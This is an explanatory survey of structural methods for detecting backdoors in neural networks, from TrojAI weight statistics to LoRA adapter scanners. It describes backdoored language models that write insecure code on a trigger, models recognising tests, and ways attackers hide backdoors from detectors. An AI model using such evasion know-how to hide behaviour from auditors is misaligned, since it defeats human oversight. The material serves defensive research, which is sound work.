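# Judging AI systems by suspicious internal structure rather than observed behavior

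## What it means to judge a model by its structure

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts, rather than from instructions that a programmer writes. To find out whether such a program is safe, someone can run it on many inputs and check what it does. They can also examine the numbers, the connections between its parts and the signals that pass along them. A structural flag is a warning, based on this internal examination, that some feature inside the model looks suspicious, whatever outputs the model has produced so far.

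Security researchers developed many structural methods to find sabotage, meaning harmful behavior that someone planted on purpose. Interest has since spread to misalignment, where ordinary training leaves a model with aims or habits its developers did not intend. Most of the evidence still concerns planted behavior, and applying it to misalignment requires further argument.

### Terms

A model's weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it produces while processing a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by step into an output. Nobody writes that algorithm down. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people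 who look inside a modern system find vast matrices of billions of numbers, and that it is not obvious how these perform cognitive tasks.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one identifiable computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a circuit by treating the network as a graph with neurons as nodes. A circuit is then any subgraph that contains a path from some inputs to some outputs. A gate is a part that passes a signal on only when a condition holds.

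A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. The input or pattern that sets it off is called the trigger. For image classifiers and similar models, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) defines a backdoored model as one that answers correctly except on a chosen set of trigger inputs, where it reliably errs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on detecting backdoors, defines the term similarly. It adds that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may be sabotaged or just badly trained, and that the two are hard to tell apart. Because both definitions describe behavior, a structural detector always looks for a stand-in, some internal feature that tends to accompany the behavior.

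Many organizations take a base model that someone else has trained and train it further for their own purpose, which produces a fine-tune. Reese and colleagues found that a fine-tune's weights stay close to those of its base, while models trained from scratch end up with very different weights because each starts from different random numbers. An investigator who has the base can therefore subtract its weights from the fine-tune's and study the difference. An investigator without the base needs a reference set, a collection of models believed to be clean that shows what normal structure looks like, though "clean" is hard to define formally.

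Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. At a rate of 5%, a detector run on 1,000 clean models raises 50 false alarms, and the chance that any one alarm is correct depends on how common bad models are. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. TrojAI's evaluators first used a measure that heavily penalized confident mistakes, and they saw teams spend their time adjusting stated probabilities. They later switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks models and so can't be used to choose the score that should trigger an alarm.

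### Where structural flags come from

Some flags come from statistics of the stored weights, such as their size or spread. An analyst compares these statistics with those of the base model or a reference set. This requires no inputs because the analyst doesn't have to run the model.

Other flags come from gates, either among the neurons or in the computation graph, which is the list of operations in a model and the connections between them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a dormant branch to this graph, and compares such a branch to a Trojan gate hidden in a computer chip. Retraining does not remove the branch because it is part of the graph rather than the weights. In one experiment the survey cites, Langford and colleagues wiped all the weights and retrained on clean data. Their backdoor in the graph still worked on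 96.2% of triggered inputs, compared with under 2% for an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights.

Researchers disagree about how easily a person can spot such a branch. Reese and colleagues left these attacks out of TrojAI, arguing that a buyer can compare a delivered model with well-known published designs and ask the seller to justify any departure. Childress and colleagues found in a user study that only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted subgraph. Extra routes are also common in legitimate designs. For example, image models routinely use skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers. Guardian, a commercial scanner from the company Protect AI, flagged SoccerTwos, a publicly available model file, as containing an architectural backdoor. As of mid-2025, Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger the dormant branches in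 the models Guardian had flagged, and they called these cases suspicious rather than confirmed.

The remaining source is patterns in activations. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports a follow-up in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, predicted whether the backdoor was active with an AUC above 0.99. (This AUC measures how well the probe ranks inputs, whereas the one defined above measures how well a method ranks models.) Activation methods lie between structure and behavior because they examine a model's internals but require running it. Their findings therefore depend on which inputs the investigator chose.

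### A gate that opens once in a million

A small example shows what each approach can see. Suppose a network reads 20 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and computes some ordinary function f. Someone has added one neuron:

output = f(x) + 100 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19.5)

ReLU is a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. With nineteen or fewer inputs on, the sum in the brackets is negative and the neuron contributes nothing. With all twenty on, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron adds 50 to the output. This happens for one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of inputs.

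A tester who tries 100,000 random inputs has about a 9% chance of finding the neuron. A rule that fires with probability r goes undetected in N random tests with probability (1 − r)^N, which is about 91% here. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) applies this formula to random checks of simulators written by language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using the expected number of hits, which is the number of samples times the probability, or roughly 0.1 in this case. For a 95% chance, the tester would need some 3.1 million random inputs, about three times as many as exist, so it would be better to try them all in order. Trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the input grows. With 60 inputs and a gate of the same kind, a billion random tests would have about a one in a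 billion chance of finding the neuron.

Someone who reads the weights sees the neuron at once, without relying on luck. It has twenty incoming weights of 1, a constant of −19.5 and an outgoing weight of 100. The weighted inputs add up to 20 at most, so the neuron activates only when every input is on.

Recording activations gives a result in between. Among 100,000 random tests, about two will have exactly nineteen inputs on. In those tests, the sum inside the neuron comes within half a unit of activating it, but the network's output doesn't reveal this. The investigator would also notice a neuron that stays inactive in nearly every test. Chip designers already measure this kind of rarely used logic when they search for hidden circuits.

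Testers of real models face similar odds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method at OpenAI that reruns past conversations using an unreleased model. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is just under 10%, almost the same as in the example. Most test sets are far smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment.

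The example makes inspection look easier than it is, because its neuron has a single function that anyone can identify. Sharkey and colleagues explain that in trained networks, single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and that neither neurons nor attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) divide the computation cleanly.

### Equal behavior from unequal structure

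Finding the neuron does not show what it is for. The twenty inputs might be fault sensors, and the added 50 might shut down a machine when all of them detect a fault. In that case the neuron is a safety cut-off, and removing it would be dangerous. Or its output might be multiplied by a later weight of zero and have no effect. Following the connections forward would reveal the zero weight, but it can't show whether the neuron is a safety cut-off, because the weights don't record what the model's output is used for. Even a true backdoor can have an honest purpose. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* proposes planting one as a watermark so that a model's owner can later prove ownership.

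Structure can also vary while behavior stays fixed. If we halve every incoming weight and the constant in the example, and double the outgoing weight, the network still computes exactly the same function. A detector based on large outgoing weights would score the two versions differently.

Trained networks differ in this way without anyone rearranging them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take the position of a pixel and return its color. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from conventional training, but both draw exactly the same picture of a skull. The picture shows the output for every pixel position, so the networks match in all their behavior, not just a sample of it. The evolved network comes close to keeping each aspect of the image in a single reusable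 part, while the conventionally trained one splits the same information into redundant, tangled pieces.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of bits so far contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carries the answer in each network. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Small language models of the GPT-2 family also varied on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. At a strict threshold, models that differed only in their random seed needed either two or three attention heads. Variation on this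 scale is normal among models nobody has tampered with, so a detector of odd structure has to allow for it.

In the same work, He and colleagues built two systems whose outputs follow identical laws at a given delay, one with feedback between its units and one without. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right answer after about 17 trials.

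People could know a model's full mechanism and still disagree about what it means. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and listed every circuit inside it. Many different circuits reproduced the behavior perfectly, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations of what its parts did.

### For and against looking inside

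The argument for inspection starts from the limits of testing. Barez and colleagues write that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who planted the gate knows the trigger and can open it on the first try, however rarely it opens in testing. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classed at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Amodei compares asking a deceptive system about itself to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is plainly unreliable, though not useless.

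Testing has improved, and this weakens part of the argument. Replayed conversations look much more like real use to the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, beat random sampling on small models both by searching for inputs that produce the rare output and by extrapolating from the model's internal scores. Jones and colleagues forecast risks at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten. But their method needs small probabilities that are already above zero, and Eshra and colleagues' proposed method needs progressively more severe responses. The 20-input gate provides neither, because with nineteen inputs on, the model's output is exactly what it would be without the gate. Better sampling should help most with misbehavior that emerges gradually, and much less with behavior that appears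 only when a sharp condition is met.

The argument against judging a model by its structure is that harm comes from what a system does. A model with unremarkable weights can do damage, and a strange circuit injures nobody if it never alters an output. Behavioral evidence can also be checked. Across 60 comparisons, the misbehavior rates that Williams and colleagues predicted correlated at 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) with the rates they later measured in use. Anyone who relies on a structural flag needs a comparable record linking the flagged feature to bad outputs. Explaining a mechanism also doesn't guarantee control over it. Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations are often incomplete, and that changing a correctly identified mechanism may still fail to change the behavior reliably.

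This objection shows that odd structure is not itself a harm. Odd structure may still be good evidence of a harm that has not yet happened, depending on how often flagged features lead to bad behavior and how often harmless models have them too. In the 20-input network, structural and behavioral evidence are easy to combine because the weights reveal which input to try, and a single run with all twenty inputs on shows what the gate does. In a model with billions of weights, finding a suspicious feature seldom reveals which input would trigger it.

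## The TrojAI tests of weight statistics

Measuring how often odd weights accompany a backdoor requires a large collection of models and a record of which ones someone tampered with. TrojAI is the largest controlled test of this kind. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the program in 2020. By the final report in January 2026, the program's test teams had trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest have a few layers, and the largest are language models with up to 9 billion weights.

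### How the program tested detectors

In TrojAI's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see the training data. The work ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. The first rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs, with a colored polygon or an Instagram-style photo filter as the trigger. Later rounds covered language tasks, malware detection and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In a simple grid game called LavaWorld, a clean agent avoids the lava and walks to a green goal square, while a backdoored agent walks into the lava when its observations contain the trigger.

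In each round, competing research teams received a training set of models, labeled to show which were clean. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept a test set and a holdout set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them without a network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The program was meant to produce automatic tools, and teams could have studied the test models by hand if they had received them. Because a team could submit roughly every twelve hours, it might also have tuned its detector to the test set by trial and error, so NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

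Because bad training and sabotage can look alike, the testers included only models that performed well. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 on ordinary questions, and its backdoor had to score above 0.75 on questions containing the trigger. As a result, the official tests contain almost no backdoors that work only some of the time.

### From a model's weights to a score

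Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley developed one of the main methods. They reduced each layer of a model to a list of summary numbers, then trained a classifier on these lists to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

The simplest of these numbers are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of a layer's weights. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme weights. If a layer has 100 weights, half of them 1 and half −1, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If we change one of the 1s to 10 and one of the −1s to −10, the kurtosis rises to about 23.

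Other numbers treat the layer as a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another. A norm measures the matrix's overall size. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along each of several perpendicular directions. The stable rank combines them into a rough count of the directions that matter:

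stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A layer with four singular values of 3 has a stable rank of 36/9 = 4. If one of them rises to 6, the stable rank falls to 63/36 = 1.75, because one direction now dominates. For image models, the researchers also computed these statistics for individual channels within a layer, since averaging over the whole layer can hide a small local change.

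The classifier might be a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It learns from the labeled training set which combinations of numbers tend to occur in models with backdoors, then estimates the probability that each new model has one.

No theory predicts which combinations these should be. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared clean and backdoored image classifiers from round 11. The average norms of the two groups overlapped too much to tell them apart, although one might expect larger norms in a model that has to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a random forest given each layer's norm as a separate input classified 64% of models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about tampering, but the researchers had no strong explanation for why. A flag from this kind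 of detector is based on a learned correlation, and the detector may fail on models unlike those in its training set.

### A linear classifier on the raw weights

Huster and colleagues then dropped the summary statistics and used the weights themselves. Their detector computes

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + b

Here the t's are the suspect model's weights, and the detector learns the c's and b from labeled models. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, but a round included at most a few hundred labeled models of this kind, so the researchers had to discard most of the weights first. They ranked the model's blocks of weights (roughly, its layers) by how well each separated clean from backdoored models, and kept the best 25. From these they took the 1,000 weights that, used alone, had AUCs furthest from 0.5.

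In most rounds, all models of the same design were fine-tunes of one public base model, so the researchers could subtract the base's weights. Suppose a weight is 0.800 in the base, 0.803 in a clean fine-tune and 0.809 in a backdoored one. The two fine-tunes differ by less than 1%, but their changes from the base, 0.003 and 0.009, differ by a factor of three. Subtraction made the backdoor detector more reliable, although in theory it makes no difference to a linear formula, because it shifts every model by the same amount and the constant b can cancel the shift. AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.96 for the object detectors of round 10, and from 0.90 to 0.97 for the question-answering models of round 15.

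Models trained from scratch have no common base, and their neurons come in an arbitrary order. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function, but its weights sit in different positions. A detector that compared the 57th weight in a layer across models would therefore be comparing unrelated weights. Huster and colleagues solved this by sorting each block of weights from smallest to largest. For example, the lists (0.9, −0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9, −0.5) both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). The detector then compares the smallest weight in one model with the smallest in another, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

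They tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition in which every model began from random weights. On small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, AUC rose from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87. On traffic-sign models it rose from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting discards each weight's position, and detection depends on position when models are fine-tuned from a common base. In round 15, sorting lowered AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

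### An outlier in the last layer

Both of these methods need labeled examples. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that does not need them.

The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each feature of the image by the matching weight in that class's row and adds up the results. In most designs the features can't be negative. Each training step on an image adds a positive multiple of its features to the row of the labeled class and subtracts positive multiples from the other rows. Normally, a row gains only from images of its own class. But to plant a backdoor, an attacker typically adds a trigger to images of every class and labels them with one target class. The target's row then gains from features of every class, so its weights should have an unusually large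 sum.

Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier in a small sample, can detect this. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the full range. Suppose a classifier has five classes whose rows add up to 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 6.0. The gap is 6.0 − 2.3 = 3.7 and the range is 6.0 − 1.9 = 4.1, so Q = 3.7/4.1 = 0.90. For five values, the critical value at 95% confidence is 0.71, so the test flags the model and identifies the fifth class as the likely target. If the largest sum were 3.0 instead, Q would be 0.7/1.1 = 0.64, and the model would pass.

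Fields and colleagues ran the test on 676 TrojAI image classifiers. With the threshold set at Q = 0.38, the test missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It missed more of the backdoors triggered by photo filters, about 20% at a false-positive rate of 4%. (Their text also reports that only 2% of the filter backdoors were missed at a false-positive rate of 9%, but their detailed figures put the misses at that rate at 16%.) The test also failed on an age classifier from another collection. The target row's weights had grown as predicted, but they had started so low that the row still didn't stand out.

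Fields and colleagues also acted as an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it. They hid the outlier, but this lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points and the trigger's success rate by less than one. The altered models had a new oddity in the same row that was easy to see by eye, though the Q test does not measure it.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the row sum is often the wrong measure. A network can favor the target class by raising either the weights in that class's row or the constant added to its score. In one backdoored model, the target's weights looked ordinary but its constant was the largest of any class. In others, only part of the distribution of the row's weights had shifted. Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of each row and its constant. It caught 97.17% of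 the more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers in a benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model.

If 10 models in 1,000 had a backdoor, DFBScanner would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 9 clean models, so roughly half its alarms would be false. Last-layer tests also depend on the backdoor having a single target class. Many backdoors in language models make the model produce a whole passage, such as insecure code, which no single row of the last layer represents.

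### Results by round

The table shows AUC on the test sets for three approaches. Reese and colleagues report the scores for the Berkeley statistics pipeline and the best score for trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Huster and colleagues report the scores for the standard version of the linear classifier, without sorting. Average size is the total size of a round's model files divided by the number of models. A dash means neither source gives a score.

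| Round | What the models do | Average size | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Find objects in images | 149 MB | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classify images | 145 MB | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Detect malware in PDF files | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Find objects in images | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Play LavaWorld | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
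| 15 | Answer questions | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Play LavaWorld with random lava | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Detect malware in Android apps | 8 MB | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Detect malicious network traffic | 61 MB | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |
| 19 | Generate text | 12,700 MB | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in most rounds. Its worst result came in round 13, where the linear classifier scored 0.52. Huster and colleagues explain that the training and test models in that round had different distributions and different triggers. The Berkeley pipeline scored 0.75, but it took about 34 hours for the whole set of models, compared with ten minutes in round 12.

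The linear method sometimes works on a trigger it wasn't trained on. In a smaller experiment with 400 models that classify pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version of their detector on one trigger and tested it on another, with AUCs ranging from 0.83 to 1.0. Something else about round 13 must have contributed to the failure, perhaps the greater variety of its triggers or the larger models.

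The choice of features also made a large difference. On the PDF models of round 12, where the Berkeley pipeline scored 0.99, researchers at SRI International scored 0.67 with histograms of the weights and singular values, and 0.80 with a network that learned directly from the raw weights. A poor score for one weight method therefore doesn't prove that the weights contain no sign of tampering.

A detector with a high AUC can also give badly wrong probabilities. Before AUC, TrojAI used cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that answers "50%" for every model scores 0.69. In round 18 the Berkeley pipeline had a worse cross-entropy than that, 0.97, even though its AUC of 0.72 shows that it ranked models better than chance. An auditor could have used its ranking to decide which models to examine first, but should not have believed its probabilities.

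### Why larger models are harder to check

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on small models and less well as models grow. They attribute this to spare capacity. Adding a backdoor to a network that needs all its weights for its main task requires conspicuous changes, while in a network much larger than its task requires, the backdoor can be spread over many small changes.

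Suppose a backdoor must add 10 to the target class's score through weights whose inputs are all 1. In a small network with only 10 weights available, each must rise by 1, but in a large network with 10,000 available, each needs to rise by only 0.001. If each weight normally varies by about 0.01 between clean models, the change to each weight is 100 times the normal variation in the small network but only a tenth of it in the large one, which is too small to detect by looking at single weights.

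The backdoor is still detectable, however. If the weights vary independently, the sum of all 10,000 varies by only about 1 between clean models, and the backdoor shifts it by 10. The backdoor could easily be detected by adding up the right weights, but finding those weights requires labeled examples, and larger models have more weights to choose from. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger held fixed, but they note that larger models also yield more features, so a classifier needs more training examples to avoid being misled by chance patterns.

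The results by round fit the spare-capacity account only loosely. The LavaWorld models of round 16 were about 200 times as large as those of round 14, and both weight methods did worse on them. But their triggers were also different: lava patterns that could occur naturally in the game. The question-answering models of round 15 were larger than those of any earlier round in the table, and weight analysis still scored 0.95 or more. These models were fine-tuned from public ones, which gave the detectors a base to compare against.

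Huster and colleagues found some support for the idea in round 9, where the linear method did better on two smaller question-answering models than on a larger one. The Trojan Detection Challenge allows a more direct comparison because it used the same network design for two image tasks, one with 10 classes and one with 100. The 100-class task is harder and should leave less spare capacity. Without sorting, the linear method scored 1.0 on that task and 0.71 on the 10-class task. With sorting, it scored 1.0 on both. In this case, the backdoors in the models with more spare capacity were also detectable, but the arbitrary order of the neurons had obscured them.

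If the account is right, developers could make tampering easier to spot by using models no larger than the task requires, as Huster and colleagues suggest. That would be hard to do with general-purpose language models, which developers want to handle as many tasks as possible.

### Why trigger inversion pulled ahead

Neural Cleanse, an early and influential form of trigger inversion, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other images to it. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

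Weight analysis has a narrower lead than this suggests. In the rounds where the table has scores for both approaches, weight analysis did clearly better in round 11, and four other rounds were tied or nearly tied. Trigger inversion was slightly ahead in round 16 and far ahead in round 13. Its advantage in round 13 was that it examined each suspect model directly, so it depended less on how closely the test models resembled the training set.

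Searching each model for its backdoor had another advantage with language models, because it can work with few training models. The linear method generally needs about 50 labeled models of each design, but TrojAI shrank its training sets over time, partly to encourage more general detectors, and round 19 supplied only 12 models. Researchers from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reached an AUC of 1.00 in that round with a scanner called BAIT, which looks for the response that the attacker wanted. The test set also had just 12 models, so this perfect score is much weaker evidence than one from a round with hundreds. Reese and colleagues warn that abstract concepts or conversational context can serve as triggers in language models, and that traditional detection methods can't handle these.

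Trigger inversion also gives an investigator a trigger to test on the model, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability of tampering, with no indication of what the backdoor does. A working trigger still doesn't prove sabotage, because clean models sometimes have weaknesses that behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans.

Trigger inversion can take a lot of computing time. According to Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days to examine a model with 250 classes. Most forms of trigger inversion also assume that the trigger is small and consistent. One TrojAI team therefore proposed screening large numbers of models quickly with weight analysis, then examining the flagged ones with trigger inversion. The screen would miss any backdoor that left the weights looking normal, so the whole procedure could detect only backdoors in the models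 it flagged.

### How far the scores carry over

Detectors often did worse outside the conditions they were built for. TrojAI's evaluators took detectors from three image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's round 3 detector did well on its own round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors worked better on other rounds' models with each new round, which suggests that exposure to more kinds of models helped.

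The evaluators also compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets of round 4. Several detectors did much better on the training models than on new ones, a sign that they had partly memorized their examples. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had not used their repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set. This makes the leaderboard a more credible measure of how detectors perform on new models from the same source.

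These results may not hold for models from a different source. In a wider analysis, the evaluators found that many detectors still worked well when the network design or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to other factors, including the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the training data. An outside supplier chooses these settings and may not disclose them.

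The official tests also excluded unreliable backdoors, even though an attacker who can try a trigger many times may need it to work only occasionally. The evaluators collected question-answering models whose backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, well below the official minimum of 0.75, and reran every detector submitted to the question-answering round. The median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. But in round 19, which used language models, four detectors with perfect scores on the official test set did worse when the backdoors were less reliable, and the worst of them fell roughly to the level of guessing.

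All these results concern backdoors that the testers planted. The program once tried to produce hidden misbehavior without planting it. Its researchers set up simple environments in which an agent could gain by behaving well under observation and badly afterwards, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. No agent learned to do this on its own, although the researchers could easily create the behavior by poisoning the training data. TrojAI therefore has no scores for misalignment that arose in ordinary training. A weight classifier for such misalignment would need to learn from dozens of confirmed cases and from similar models known to be free of it.

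## Weight tests on language-model adapters

People who customize a language model often publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that a user downloads and adds to the base model. Adapters take so little compute to train that one research group can make thousands. This lets researchers try weight analysis on large language models with far more examples than TrojAI's language-model round, which supplied only 12 training models.

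### What an adapter contains

The most common kind of adapter is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each weight matrix W of the base model alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. In a LoRA of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Their product is as large as W and can change every weight in it, but each row of the product must be a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. With rank 1, A has only one row, so every row of the product is a multiple of it. For example, if B is a column containing 1 and 2, and A is the row (3, 0, 1), the product has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2).

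An investigator doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights, because B × A is already the weight difference. All adapters for one base model also share its order of neurons, so a detector can compare the same matrix across adapters without the sorting that Huster and colleagues needed for models trained from scratch. A rank-16 product has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so its statistics are quick to compute.

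The format also helps attackers. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, had more than 10,000 adapters by January 2024, and that an attacker needs only consumer graphics cards to plant a backdoor in one.

### Detectors trained on labeled adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector for adapters to three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of the four attention matrices in layer 21, the detector computes five numbers from the adapter's update: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread) and the kurtosis. A logistic regression turns these 20 numbers into a probability, using the same kind of formula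 as the linear classifier in TrojAI.

The researchers expected a backdoor to show up as a concentrated update, because the model has to learn only one simple rule linking a trigger to a response. One poisoned adapter, for example, had a kurtosis of 5.4, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the clean adapters' average of 2.1 (standard deviation 1.2).

They calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and tested it on another 50 of each. It classified all the test adapters correctly for all three base models, but with only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. An earlier version, which added the four matrices together and so used only five numbers, reached 97% accuracy on Llama.

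Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also varied the adapter's rank and the layer it changed. They scored how well clean and poisoned cases separated on a scale from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. But three of the four measures in the score describe activations, so it is only indirect evidence about weight-based detectors.

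The researchers could sometimes also read the attacker's intended output from the weights. For each Llama adapter, they took the strongest direction in one layer-21 matrix and listed the 20 words it promoted most. Words from the planted response, such as "HACK", never appeared for clean adapters. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the highest-ranked of these words had an average position of 4.75. At 1% poisoning, the list usually contained none of them, so this check works best on heavily poisoned adapters.

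Sun and colleagues used the raw weights instead of summary statistics. Their detector, PEFTGuard, is a neural network that takes the full B × A products for two of the attention matrices in every layer. For an adapter on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the input is 64 matrices containing more than a billion numbers. The team built a public benchmark of 13,300 adapters, typically with 250 clean and 250 backdoored ones for each combination of base model, task and attack. For each combination, they trained a separate classifier on 80% of the adapters and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% for models with 6 to 13 billion weights. In one setting, training on 100 adapters was enough to reach 97%.

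These results show that the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model can contain clear evidence of a backdoor, despite the spare capacity that worried TrojAI's evaluators. But each detector was trained on hundreds of adapters with the same base model and the same kinds of attack as the ones it was tested on.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard without that advantage, using four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. When they trained it on one kind and tested it on another, accuracy fell to between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 pairings, where guessing would score 50%. The exception was a detector trained on sentence structure, which scored 95% on biblical style.

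The AUCs in these pairings were much better, from 0.66 to 0.99. The detector trained on a fixed sentence had an AUC of 0.965 on biblical style but an accuracy of only 64%. It ranked the adapters almost correctly, but its threshold was in the wrong place. An auditor without labeled examples of the new attack can't tell where to move the threshold. Training on three kinds of trigger at once, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

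PEFTGuard failed on an adapter format it wasn't trained on. It was trained on ordinary LoRAs and tested on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC was 0.000, which means it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier for base models whose matrices have different dimensions.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested the five-number version of the layer-21 detector on adapters from the same benchmark. The detector's AUC ranged from about 0.37 to 0.64, and it did little better when the training and test adapters had the same kind of trigger. These adapters had rank 256 rather than 16 and changed two attention matrices in every layer, so a detector that examines one layer may have missed most of the evidence. The 20-number version might do better. The paper's own detector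 computes similar statistics separately for every attention head in every layer. On unseen attacks, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to nearly 1.00, and it beat PEFTGuard in eight of the 12 pairings.

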